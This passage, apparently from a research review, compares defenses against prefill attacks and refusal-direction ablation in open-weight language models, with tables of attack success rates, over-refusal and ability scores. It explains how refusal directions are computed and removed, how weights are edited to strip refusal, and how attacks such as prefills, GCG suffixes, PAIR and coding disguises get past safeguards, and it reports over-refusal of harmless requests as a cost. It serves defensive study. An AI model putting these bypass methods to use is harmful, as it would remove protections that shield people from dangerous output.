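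This training closely resembles a prefill attack because in both, the model processes part of a harmful answer that someone else wrote. A prefill therefore puts the model close to the state that the training targeted, whereas an attack through the prompt first has to get the model to start a harmful answer. Rerouting lowers the probability of the rest of a harmful answer given its opening, which ordinary refusal training leaves high.

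Zou and colleagues argue more broadly that the activations behind a harmful output don't depend on the attack that elicited it. If so, a defender needs training examples of harmful outputs but not of every possible attack. Results on other kinds of forcing are consistent with this. An attacker can optimize an input image until the model begins its answer by agreeing. Rerouting cut the success rate of this attack on one model from 91.0% to 14.3%. Rerouting also reduced harmful actions when the attacker forced the model to begin with a function call.

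### Rerouting can begin during the prefill

To check the mechanism, Zou and colleagues gave Llama-3 models with and without circuit breakers the opening of an answer about making an illegal drug, then compared their activations token by token. The activations were nearly the same at layer 5, but from layer 10 onward their cosine similarity fell sharply while the models were still processing the prefill. The circuit-breaker model's activations also often grew much larger, which the rerouting loss allows because cosine similarity ignores magnitude.

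The timing fits Kwon's finding that adding a harm direction restored refusal only when the tokens it was added to included the prefilled ones. A circuit breaker works on those tokens automatically because its corrections are built into the weights that process them.

Mistral-7B showed the same early change, and both models also showed it with an opening about explosives. But when the researchers disguised the spelling of the drug's name, Mistral's activations changed mainly after generation began. Zou and colleagues say this is common under attack, with the model starting a harmful answer and then switching to meaningless text before it reveals anything useful. Their plots illustrate the mechanism but cover only three openings, so they don't establish how often it works in time.

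### Results on short prefills

The attack success rates give better evidence of that. For each HarmBench request, Zou and colleagues prefilled the model's answer with one sentence agreeing to help and restating the request. HarmBench's classifier judged the answers, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

With circuit breakers, Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 4.9% of requests both with a prefill and with no attack, so the prefill gave the attacker no advantage. On Llama-3-8B, the rate rose from 1.2% with no attack to 3.3% with a prefill. Some attacks through the prompt succeeded more often. PAIR, in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request, succeeded 23.3% of the time on Mistral and 7.5% on Llama-3. A version of Mistral trained specifically against the GCG suffix attack gave harmful answers to 46.9% of prefilled requests, so training against one attack protected it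 much less against another.

Zou and colleagues also tested Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B from Gray Swan AI, where several of them worked. Prefills succeeded against it 0.0% of the time, and it scored higher than the original model on general ability tests. But Cygnet combines circuit breakers with other methods for controlling activations, and the paper doesn't separate their effects, so the result can't be credited to rerouting alone.

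In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared their defense, DeepRefusal, with circuit breakers as a baseline. They used 500 requests from three standard sets and included prefix augmentation in the comparison.

| Model | Tested by | No added defense | Circuit breaker | Prefix augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Zou and colleagues | 95.0% | 4.9% | not tested |
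| Llama-3-8B | Zou and colleagues | 84.9% | 3.3% | not tested |
| Mistral-7B | Xie and colleagues | 95.8% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Xie and colleagues | 86.8% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Xie and colleagues | 30.1% | 5.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-7B | Xie and colleagues | 17.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

In Xie and colleagues' table, circuit breakers stopped at least 94% of prefill attacks on every model, and DeepRefusal improved on them by only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points on three of the four. For prefills, this contradicts the paper's text, which says the experiments show existing defenses, even the best ones, being "easily bypassed" by prefill attacks and by attacks on the refusal direction. The claim does hold for ordinary refusal training, under which prefills succeeded 82.7% of the time on Llama-3.

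The table also shows that rerouting did better than prefix augmentation on Llama-3, worse on Llama-2 and equally well on the other two models. Against short prefills, working on activations therefore has no clear advantage over training on late refusals. The difference was larger for attacks the models hadn't trained on. GCG succeeded 50% of the time against the prefix-augmented Llama-3 and 0% against the circuit breaker.

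In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, a third group (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the circuit breaker models that Zou and colleagues published. Prefills succeeded 5.42% of the time on Mistral and 3.33% on Llama-3, very close to the original figures.

Some of the remaining successful attacks may be scoring errors, because the outputs of models with circuit breakers are hard to score. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) found that the HarmBench classifier tends to judge an answer by its first few tokens, even if the rest is nonsense. When the Llama-3 circuit breaker was attacked by optimizing its input vectors directly, this classifier counted the attack as successful on 90% of requests, compared with 29% for StrongREJECT, a classifier that scores how harmful the answer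 is. Manual checking should have limited this error in the original prefill results, but figures from the HarmBench classifier alone may overstate the harm.

### Longer prefills and newer models

The original test used one generic prefill per request, so its 3.3% isn't comparable to Struppek and colleagues' any-attack rate. Zou and colleagues point out that an opening with specific harmful content can work better than a generic one.

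Deep prefills are a harder test. *Any-Depth Alignment* used harmful openings of up to 2,500 tokens and found that prefix augmentation worked less well as the prefill got longer. After a 500-token prefill, a prefix-augmented Gemma-2-9B refused only 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the request set. The comparison didn't include circuit breakers. Its scoring rule also checked for stock refusals in the next 50 tokens, so it would have missed cases where a circuit breaker reduced the answer to gibberish.

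Longer prefills might weaken circuit breakers less than they weaken prefix augmentation. Prefix augmentation covers only openings up to a certain length, whereas rerouting applies its loss to every token, so a longer harmful opening gives it more tokens to act on. But the harmful answers in the circuit breakers' training set were short, and activations hundreds of tokens into a technical document may look quite different. Nobody seems to have run the test that would settle this.

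The evidence on newer models comes mainly from *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a J.P. Morgan study of defenses against abliteration, which is the editing of a model's weights to remove refusal. The researchers used representation rerouting, with its published default settings, to retrain eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen3-14B and Phi-4. They tested the models against four weight-editing attacks and a short prefill.

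On Qwen2.5-7B, the average harm score under prefilling was 0.098 with rerouting and 0.101 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The low score without rerouting shows that the prefill was weak against this model, but a larger reduction was still possible, since INSEP, whose training includes prefix augmentation, scored 0.022.

The default training probably barely changed the model. Its coherence, over-refusal and score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also stayed almost the same. Brugere and colleagues combine harm, answer quality and retained knowledge into a single score, where higher is better. Rerouting raised this score from 0.376 to 0.766 on Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.251 to 0.583 on Mistral-7B, but changed it by at most about 0.05 on the other six models. The defaults were designed for one Llama model and one Mistral model, and they seem to work only within those two families.

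Tuning helps a great deal. Brugere and colleagues trained 100 versions of the rerouting defense with different settings on Qwen2.5-7B, and the best scored 0.763, compared with 0.459 for the defaults. That score averages over all five attacks, so it doesn't show how well the tuned version resists prefills. Still, the improvement suggests that the null result reflects the settings more than the method. Developers therefore can't assume that the published recipe will work on a new model. The largest model in these tests is also small by current standards.

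### Gibberish instead of a refusal

Xie and colleagues object that circuit breakers tend to produce gibberish, which is a poor substitute for a refusal in applications where people need a clear and timely answer. This matters little when the user is an attacker, but when a circuit breaker activates by mistake, someone with a harmless question gets nonsense and no explanation.

Brugere and colleagues found a severe case in Mistral-7B, where rerouting brought average harm down to 0.011 but only 62% of the model's answers were coherent. They treat this as a degraded model that scores well for the wrong reason. That seems a little harsh if some of the incoherent answers were to harmful requests, since the training aims to make those answers incoherent. Still, an operator would want to know how much of the incoherence affects ordinary users.

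As a remedy, Zou and colleagues suggest software that reads the activations, detects when the circuit breaker has been triggered, and replaces the output with a message. This would work on a hosted service but not with downloaded weights, because the user can leave out the software.

### Over-refusal depends on the retain set

Zou and colleagues measured over-refusal on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They counted both stock refusals and text so improbable that it was probably gibberish. Adding a circuit breaker raised the rate from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3 (from 11 requests to 31) and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6% of the same requests, but the circuit breaker still nearly tripled Llama-3's rate.

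The increase in refusals can be much larger on harmless requests that look like attacks. Yousefpour and colleagues gave the published Llama-3 circuit breaker harmless prompts from WildJailbreak that resemble jailbreaks in form. It answered 52.4% of them, compared with 92.0% for the original model. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, both models scored about 85%.

XSTest was part of the retain set, which probably explains the difference. When Yousefpour and colleagues retrained the circuit breaker with their own data, which included WildJailbreak, it answered 89.2% of the WildJailbreak prompts. So the method can avoid this kind of over-refusal if the retain set covers such requests. But the retrained version let through 7.92% of prefill attacks, compared with 3.33% for the published one. Some of the original's robustness may therefore have come from being too easily triggered.

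Prefix-augmented models also refuse harmless prompts, perhaps more often than models with circuit breakers do. Xie and colleagues tested both methods on 200 harmless prompts that sound harmful, and the models with circuit breakers refused less often for all four base models. On Llama-3, the refusal rate was 16.5% with circuit breakers and 20.0% with prefix augmentation. On Llama-2, the rates were 17.0% and 43.0%.

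### Harms outside the training set

A circuit breaker's protection also depends on the harmful examples used to train it. Zou and colleagues split the circuit breaker set into six categories of harm, trained a separate Llama-3 model on each, and tested every model on all six. Each model was well protected against its own category. Its protection against the others depended on how similar they were to that category, and training on a broad category such as illegal activities generalized better than training on cybercrime. Mistral was less sensitive to the choice of training category.

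The effect of a circuit breaker depends on the form of the answer as well as its subject. Simko and colleagues rewrote 159 harmful requests and answers with random capital letters or in five other languages, and measured how far the circuit breaker moved the activations compared with the plain English versions. A ratio of 1 would mean that rerouting worked equally well on both. For the least affected rewriting of each text, the ratio averaged 0.63 by ordinary distance and 0.49 by cosine distance.

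This weakness showed up when Xie and colleagues tested attacks on the Llama-3 circuit breaker. Disguising the request as a coding task succeeded 45.7% of the time, while prefills succeeded only 0.6% of the time. This fits Chua and colleagues' finding that a coding disguise weakens the model's harm signal. So the activations behind a harmful output depend to some extent on the attack. Short prefills are a favorable case for the defense because they leave the harmful content in plain language, much like the training set. Prefills written as code, or on subjects the training set doesn't cover, might succeed more often.

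### Does rerouting damage mathematical ability?

Xie and colleagues also report that circuit breakers lowered Llama-3's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, from 75.44 to 42.84. They suggest that suppressing harmful activations disrupts language modeling in general, which would be a serious objection to the method if true.

The paper's table very probably contains a mistake. It lists the same scores for the Llama-3 and Mistral circuit breakers, 58.82 on MMLU and 42.84 on GSM8K. These scores are plausible for Mistral, whose original scores were 59.00 and 41.70. Two different models are very unlikely to match to the second decimal place on both tests, so the Mistral figures seem to have ended up in the Llama-3 row.

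| Llama-3-8B, original → circuit breaker | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 65.6 → 65.0 | 78.6 → 78.5 |
| Simko and colleagues | 63.72 → 63.57 | 75.36 → 75.44 |
| Xie and colleagues | 63.82 → 58.82 | 75.44 → 42.84 |

Simko and colleagues provide the most useful check, since they had a competing method to promote and still found no loss. The largest drop in Zou and colleagues' results for Llama-3 was 1.8 points, on a test of everyday reasoning.

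### Later variants

Yousefpour and colleagues' successor, representation bending, replaces the cosine with differences between activations. Let v_s be the change that training makes to an activation on safe text, and v_u the change on unsafe text. The loss is

L = ½‖v_s‖ − α‖v_u‖ − β × cos(A_u) + γ × KL

The first term keeps safe activations in place, and the second pushes unsafe ones away. The third rewards similarity among A_u, the trained model's activations on unsafe requests, so that the model gives one consistent refusal instead of random text. The last term keeps the model's predictions on safe text close to those of the original model.

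On Mistral, prefills succeeded against this model 0.83% of the time, compared with 5.42% for the published circuit breaker. On Llama-3, they succeeded more often against this model, at 4.17% compared with 3.33%. These rates are consistent with a test of 240 requests, so the difference is 11 requests on Mistral (2 successes instead of 13) but only two on Llama-3. Yousefpour and colleagues also trained Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-14B this way, but they tested those models with harmful prompts, not prefills.

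The third term doesn't fully solve the gibberish problem. In one example, the trained Llama-3 refused a request to write a deceptive email when left to answer freely, but when the researchers forced it to begin the email, it continued with random tokens.

Representation bending also seems harder to train safely. The rerouting loss can't go below zero, but the term −α‖v_u‖ keeps falling as unsafe activations move further away, so the stopping point must be chosen carefully. Simko and colleagues tested the published Llama-3 version and found that its GSM8K score fell from 75.36 to 49.05. Yousefpour and colleagues report that the average score on eight ability tests, including GSM8K, fell by only 1.2 points. The GSM8K drop alone would lower that average by 3.3 points, so the two results are hard to reconcile unless the groups ran the tests differently.

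Simko and colleagues' own variant uses a triplet loss, which compares two distances instead of making one as large as possible. For a harmful text it is

L = ReLU(d(h′, p) − d(h′, h) + m)

Here h is the original activation, h′ is the new one, p is the average of the new harmful activations, and m is a margin. If h′ is 2 units from p and 5 from h, and the margin is 1, the loss is ReLU(2 − 5 + 1) = 0, so training doesn't move that activation further. The loss therefore gathers harmful activations in one region away from their original positions, but doesn't keep pushing them away indefinitely. A corresponding term keeps harmless activations near their original positions and away from that region.

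On Llama-3, this kept the GSM8K score at 74.30 and lowered the success rate of a stronger version of GCG from 13.75% to 0%, as judged by the HarmBench classifier. Its ratio for rewritten texts was 0.80 by ordinary distance, higher than the circuit breaker's. But the main experiments used optimized suffixes and input vectors, so they don't show whether the triplet loss works better than rerouting against prefills.

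## Does training refusal to survive the loss of its internal signal also protect against prefills?

Circuit breakers disrupt the activations behind harmful text, while another group of defenses targets refusal. Removing a single direction from a model's activations often stops it from refusing, so these defenses train the model to refuse while that direction is missing. The training makes refusal much harder to remove, but it doesn't reliably protect against prefills. On Llama-3-8B it gives no protection unless the training data also include harmful openings, which prefix augmentation already provides. It does seem to help on some other models.

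### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a direction in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the template markers after the instruction, just before the answer starts. For each layer and marker, they computed a difference in means:

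r = (average activation on harmful instructions) − (average activation on harmless instructions)

This gives one candidate direction per layer and marker. They kept the candidate that worked best on a separate set of instructions. Removing it had to stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it had to make the model refuse harmless ones, with as little other change as possible.

To remove the direction, they scaled r to length 1 and subtracted from every activation h its component along r. This is directional ablation:

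h′ = h − r(r · h)

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and let h = (5, 5) and r = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product r · h is 3 + 4 = 7, so h extends 7 units along r. Subtracting 7r = (4.2, 5.6) from h leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of h′ and r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so nothing remains along r. The part of h at right angles to r hasn't changed.

Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction r at every layer and every token, so that no layer could reintroduce it. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions before the ablation, but afterward their refusal rates fell sharply and they gave harmful answers. Adding r at a single layer made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma-7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

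An attacker who has the weights can make the change permanent by applying the same subtraction to every matrix that writes into the activations. On HarmBench, Qwen-7B gave harmful answers to 79.2% of requests after this edit. Llama-2-7B did so for 22.6% with its default system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) and for 79.9% without it.

Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification, however. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differ. The directions for safety refusals are more similar to each other than to those for refusals of unclear or impossible requests. Some components of refusal also remained after ablation. In the small models that Kwon studied, removing any one direction or layer didn't selectively stop refusal, and heavier ablation made the output incoherent.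 But in the models that the defenses below start from, removing one direction greatly weakens refusal.

### Training the model to refuse without the direction

The defenses share a simple idea. Ordinary refusal training rewards the model for refusing a harmful request x, and the model can do this by relying on r. If r is missing during training, the model can only lower its loss by producing the refusal from other information in its activations. The loss is

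−log P(refusal | x, activations with r removed)

There is good evidence that removing r resembles what many jailbreaks do. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) measured how four attacks on the prompt change the activations of three models. Successful attacks moved the activations away from refusal, roughly along −r. When the researchers reset the component along r to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks succeeded far less often. Removing r in training therefore simulates these attacks without the computation needed to run them.

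It's unclear whether removing the refusal signal during training simulates a prefill, since a prefill leaves the model's processing of the prompt unchanged. Yang and colleagues found that the refusal signal fades as the model processes the prefilled tokens, so a model that can refuse without this signal might still refuse after a prefill. But the target answers in this training begin with a refusal, so the model never has to recover from a harmful opening.

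Yu and colleagues' method, ReFAT, recomputes the direction every four training steps because the activations shift as the weights change. Each time, it uses 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests to compute a separate direction for each layer. It removes these directions from the activations of the harmful requests with probability 0.5, usually in the last three quarters of the layers, and trains the model to refuse those requests. It leaves the activations of harmless requests unaltered and trains the model to answer them helpfully.

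On Llama-3-8B, ReFAT lowered the attack success rate under ablation from 53.3% to 10.4%, while the same refusal training without ablation lowered it only to 50.8%. ReFAT also lowered the success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites the request, from 29.9% to 11.5%.

Yu and colleagues didn't test prefills. Their closest evidence is that when they ablated the direction in the trained Llama-3, the model often began in a friendly, compliant tone and then declined. This is a kind of late refusal, but the model had opened only with a remark about the question, whereas a prefill can commit it to an answer.

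Xie and colleagues tested a variant of their own method that recomputes the direction as ReFAT does. Prefills succeeded against it 76.2% of the time, and ablation succeeded 75.8% of the time. Yu and colleagues measured a far lower ablation success rate for ReFAT itself, so the variant's results are weak evidence of how ReFAT would do against prefills.

### Separating the two parts of DeepRefusal

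Xie and colleagues' main method, DeepRefusal, computes r once before training and keeps it fixed, because they found that a recomputed direction was unstable. During training it removes r at random places. It selects each layer l with probability p, and each token t with probability p:

h′ = h − Q × M × r(r · h)

Here Q is 1 if the layer is selected, M is 1 if the token is selected, and each is 0 otherwise. With p = 0.5, each activation loses its component along r a quarter of the time. The refusal signal is therefore missing in some places, and the model has to rebuild the refusal from what is left. The selected tokens can be in the request or the answer.

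DeepRefusal also includes prefix augmentation, with harmful openings of 20 to 25 tokens, a much narrower range than in Qi and colleagues' version.

Because the method has two parts, its low success rates don't show which part is responsible. Xie and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B include all four combinations:

| Training on refusals | Prefill | Ablation | Coding disguise | GCG suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
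| Without prefixes or removal of r | 82.7% | 83.5% | 58.8% | 62% |
| With harmful prefixes | 3.0% | 77.7% | 46.7% | 50% |
| With r removed at random | 83.7% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 50% |
| With both (DeepRefusal) | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% |

Removing r during training made the model almost immune to ablation but did not protect it against prefills, which succeeded on 83.7% of requests with the removal and 82.7% without it. Training on harmful prefixes stopped nearly all the prefill attacks, but ablation still worked 77.7% of the time.

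Prefix augmentation therefore accounts for almost all of DeepRefusal's protection against short prefills. Adding the random removal lowered the success rate from 3.0% to 0.4%, or from 15 of 500 requests to 2. On Llama-2, Mistral and Gemma, it prevented only one or two further successes. The result could differ for longer prefills, but DeepRefusal's training covers openings of at most 25 tokens, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to do better there.

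Xie and colleagues also varied p on Llama-3-8B, keeping the harmful prefixes throughout:

| p | Prefill | Ablation | Coding disguise | GCG suffix | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 77.7% | 46.7% | 50% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 79.7% | 14.0% | 34% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 73.5% | 0.8% | 22% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 2% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2% | 40.5% |
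| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 49.5% |

At p = 0.3, every prefill failed but ablation still worked on 73.5% of requests. Resistance to ablation appeared only between 0.3 and 0.5.

The paper's tables differ slightly for p = 0.5. For prefills, the success rate is 0.4% in one table and 0.0% in another. For ablation, the rates are 0.2% and 3.3%, and over-refusal is 29.0% in one table and 28.5% in another. The figures may come from separate training runs. The discrepancies don't affect the main pattern, but they are a reason to ignore differences of a few tenths of a point between methods.

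### Removing one direction after another

Brugere and colleagues object that training against one estimated direction makes the protection depend on that estimate. An attacker can compute another direction from different prompts or at a different layer, and remove that one instead.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, try to solve this by building several independent routes to refusal. The term "fail-closed" comes from security engineering, where it describes a system that denies access when part of it fails. They argue that current models fail open, because losing one direction is enough to make them comply.

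Their method runs for ten rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. Find a direction that controls refusal in the current model. The search starts from the difference in means and improves it by gradient descent, so that removing the direction stops refusals and adding it causes them.
2. Combine it with the directions from all earlier rounds, and remove the whole set from the activations.
3. Fine-tune the model to refuse harmful requests with the whole set missing, while keeping its predictions on harmless requests close to the original model's.

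If the directions in step 2 overlap, subtracting them one after another would put back some of what earlier subtractions removed. Coalson and Hong therefore first convert them into perpendicular unit vectors, which form the columns of a matrix Q, and then compute h′ = h − QQᵀh.

On Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions from the finished model raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 0% to only 1%. In a comparison model trained with only the latest direction removed in each round, the rate rose from 0% to 97%. Removing the earlier directions during training evidently matters, because otherwise the model can keep relying on them.

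The redundancy has limits, though. The last five directions were hardly active on any of the prompts tested. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds may have produced nonlinear mechanisms instead. An attacker who searched for a new direction in the finished Llama-3 could still get harmful answers to 17% of requests, compared with 93% for the original model.

This training includes no harmful prefixes, so it tests whether redundancy alone protects against prefills. Coalson and Hong prefilled the first 5 to 25 tokens of an answer that agreed to the request. Averaged over five models and all prefill lengths, training reduced the success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%, but results varied widely by model. The trained versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers to at most 5.5% of requests, while prefills still succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time on Llama-3-8B. The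 overall average implies a rate of at most about 25% for Llama-2-7B.

Llama-3-8B is also the only model on which Xie and colleagues tested the two parts of DeepRefusal separately. The best evidence that removing directions doesn't help against prefills therefore comes from one model, and three other models show large gains.

It's unclear how much of those gains came from removing the directions, because Coalson and Hong compared their trained models only with the original ones in this test. Further refusal training might have helped without any ablation. Xie and colleagues' results make this less likely. When they trained refusal without prefixes, the success rate of prefills fell only from 95.8% to 91.0% on Mistral-7B and from 17.5% to 10.0% on Gemma-7B, and it rose from 30.1% to 64.5% on Llama-2-7B. But they tested mostly different models, and Coalson and Hong used refusals that each model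 had written itself, which may be easier to learn from.

### Searching for the worst perturbation

Latent adversarial training (LAT) doesn't choose a direction in advance. It searches for whatever change to the activations does the most damage, and then trains the model to refuse in spite of it. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed a targeted version. For each harmful request, gradient descent finds a perturbation δ, up to a maximum length, that makes a particular harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. They add δ at four layers, and only at the tokens of the request. The model then trains on the loss

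−log P(refusal | x, δ) − log(1 − P(harmful answer | x, δ))

along with a further term that preserves its behavior on harmless requests.

On Llama-3-8B, prefills succeeded 48.8% of the time against the original model, 13.5% after refusal training alone and 6.8% after the full method. The full method also perturbs the model's input vectors, so the drop from 13.5% to 6.8% isn't necessarily due to the perturbed activations. The aim of the search clearly matters, though, because an untargeted version, which only makes refusal less likely and doesn't push toward a harmful answer, protected much less well against prefills.

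The 13.5% is surprising because that training used neither harmful prefixes nor perturbations, while prefills still worked 82.7% of the time on the same model after Xie and colleagues' refusal training. The two groups scored answers differently, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The second term of the loss probably explains much of the gap. If training applies this term token by token, as Sheshadri and colleagues do in their experiments on removing knowledge, it penalizes each harmful token given the harmful tokens before it. This makes the model less likely to continue a harmful opening, which prefix augmentation also does by a different method. Neither group tested this explanation.

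LAT protects much less well against ablation than against prefills. Xie and colleagues found that prefills succeeded 0.0% of the time against a LAT version of Llama-3-8B, while ablation succeeded 91.0%. Other groups measured lower rates for ablation, 45.0% (Yu and colleagues) and 51.5% (Coalson and Hong), but these are still far above the rates for prefills.

One possible reason is that the perturbations concentrate refusal in fewer directions. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) examined Llama-2-7B after an earlier, untargeted form of LAT in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*. The two main directions of difference between harmful and harmless activations accounted for about 74% of the variance, compared with 54% in the original model. They had expected the training to spread refusal over more directions.

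When Abbas and colleagues ablated each model's own refusal direction, the LAT model still refused 16.9% of harmful requests and the original model 20.4%. That difference is small enough to be chance, so the test shows no benefit from LAT. A third version, trained with perturbed input vectors instead, refused 38.1%.

### Are the two kinds of resistance separate?

The results on Llama-3-8B suggest that resistance to ablation and resistance to prefills are separate. DeepRefusal trained without harmful prefixes resists ablation but not prefills. Prefix augmentation and LAT resist prefills but not ablation. The same is true of a DeepRefusal variant that uses a different direction for each layer, with attack success rates of 0.4% for prefills and 77.4% for ablation.

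A second set of tests on prefix augmentation seems to contradict this. Coalson and Hong fine-tuned models on harmful prefixes followed by refusals, then ablated the difference-in-means direction. On Llama-3-8B, the attack succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 77.7% in Xie and colleagues' test of the same method. If their result holds, training on late refusals would protect against ablation too.

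The difference may be due to over-refusal. Coalson and Hong's prefix-augmented Llama-3 answered only 26% of the harmless requests they took from XSTest, and the original answered 98%. Xie and colleagues' version refused only 20.0% of a similar set. A model that refuses nearly anything suspicious may well go on refusing after it loses one direction. Coalson and Hong's results for other models fit this explanation:

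| Model | Harmless-sounding requests answered, original → prefix-augmented | Ablation success, original → prefix-augmented |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 72% → 30% | 66.5% → 1.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% → 26% | 92.0% → 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98% → 40% | 91.0% → 1.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% → 100% | 60.0% → 42.5% |

Ablation stopped working on the three models that had begun to refuse most harmless-sounding requests, but still worked on Gemma-2-9B, which hadn't. The training seems to have had little effect on Gemma-2-9B overall, since jailbreaks through the prompt also worked nearly as well as before. Four models are too few to tell whether over-refusal causes the resistance or both result from stronger training.

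The two kinds of protection may also overlap somewhat. Yang and colleagues' J-Anchor makes many prefills fail by pushing activations only along refusal directions, so prefills must work partly because the refusal signal fades. Training that makes refusal less dependent on one signal could therefore help, as it seems to have done on the Gemma-2 models and Qwen2.5-14B.

Kwon's conclusion that refusal is already "distributed and redundant in representation space but fragile at the response site" may explain why this help is unreliable. If Kwon is right, extra routes to refusal help against a prefill only when they can take over in the middle of an answer, and training on answers that begin with a refusal never requires that. Some models may generalize from refusing at the start of an answer to refusing partway through, but Llama-3-8B evidently doesn't.

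Some models that keep refusing after losing their internal refusal signal also resist prefills, but a developer can't infer one property from the other. Coalson and Hong say that some models may still need explicit training on prefills. Brugere and colleagues seem to agree, since INSEP has a loss term for prefills separate from the one that protects against ablation.

### What removing the direction adds against other attacks

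If prefix augmentation already handles short prefills, removing directions in training is useful mainly against other attacks, where it helps a lot. On Llama-3-8B, removing r lowered the success rate of the coding disguise from 58.8% to 5.2%, while harmful prefixes alone lowered it only to 46.7%. Against GCG suffixes, either method alone still let through 50% of attacks, but the two together let through 2%, possibly because GCG both suppresses the refusal signal and makes the model start its answer by agreeing, so a defense has to deal with both.

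Coalson and Hong found direct evidence of the suppression in their prefix-augmented Gemma-2-9B. FlipAttack, which disguises a request by reversing its word order, succeeded against this model 82% of the time and weakened the activation along the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring the direction during generation reduced the success rate to 0%, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%. Unlike training on harmful prefixes, training without the direction prepares the model for this kind of attack.

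Averaged over six prompt attacks and five models, the attack success rate was 1.6% with fail-closed training, 2.1% with LAT, and 11.1% with prefix augmentation. The difference between fail-closed training and LAT is not reliable. Much of the gap between fail-closed training and prefix augmentation comes from Gemma-2-9B, where prefix augmentation hardly worked.

Fail-closed training also resisted an attack that tries up to 7,200 random misspellings of each request until one works. On Llama-2-7B, the attack succeeded on 98% of requests against the original model, 58% with prefix augmentation and 14% with fail-closed training. On Gemma-2-2B, however, it succeeded on 12% with either method.

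DeepRefusal's benefits vary between models too. On Mistral-7B, the coding disguise still succeeded 73.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% against a circuit breaker. On Llama-2-7B, ablation still worked on 36.9% of requests. On Llama-3-8B, Coalson and Hong also found that ablation succeeded 16.0% of the time, while Xie and colleagues had measured 0.2%.

Resistance to ablation is only useful where attackers can access the activations or weights, so a company that hosts its own model could use a lower p. At p = 0.3, Xie and colleagues' Llama-3 stopped almost every coding disguise and every prefill, with an over-refusal rate only 3.5 points higher than with prefix augmentation alone. It remained vulnerable to ablation, which callers of a hosted model can't carry out, and GCG suffixes still worked on 22% of requests.

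### Costs

On Llama-3-8B, the over-refusal rate rises quickly once p exceeds 0.5, from 28.5% at 0.5 to 40.5% at 0.7 and 49.5% at 1, so Xie and colleagues recommend 0.5. At that setting, DeepRefusal refuses more harmless requests than prefix augmentation on Llama-3 and slightly more on Gemma-7B, but fewer on Llama-2-7B (21.5% compared with 43.0%) and Mistral-7B (8.5% compared with 36.0%). Removing the direction therefore doesn't always make a model more cautious.

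DeepRefusal also lowers scores on MT-Bench, a test in which a judge model rates conversations out of 10:

| Model | Original | Refusals only | Prefix augmentation | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.89 | 6.27 | 6.28 | 5.94 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.09 | 4.82 | 4.63 | 4.71 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.55 | 5.33 | 5.40 | 5.65 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.40 | 4.47 | 4.53 | 4.63 |

Most of the drop in score comes from the fine-tuning on refusals itself. Removing the direction lowered the score further only on Llama-3, and the other three models scored slightly higher with DeepRefusal than with prefix augmentation. Circuit breakers lowered scores less in the same tests, by at most 0.25.

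ReFAT and fail-closed training also seem to reduce general performance less than DeepRefusal does. ReFAT lowered Llama-3's MT-Bench score from 7.24 to 6.98, and fail-closed training lowered the average over five models from 6.6 to 6.3. Both groups used a judge model other than the usual one, so their scores aren't directly comparable with Xie and colleagues'.

Coalson and Hong compared their fail-closed training with DeepRefusal on a newer model, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. Attacks succeeded less often on average against DeepRefusal (0.7%, compared with 1.9%), but it answered only 38% of harmless-sounding requests, while the fail-closed model answered all of them. On two other models, fail-closed training reduced the share of such requests answered, from 100% to 76% on Gemma-2-9B and from 72% to 46% on Llama-2-7B.

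The methods also differ in how much computation they need. DeepRefusal needs about as much as ordinary fine-tuning, and ReFAT needs about 50% more forward passes. Fail-closed training roughly doubles the work per step and repeats training for up to ten rounds, though six or seven rounds gave most of the benefit on Gemma-2-2B. LAT needs about 11 times as many forward and backward passes per update as ordinary fine-tuning because it searches for a new perturbation each time.

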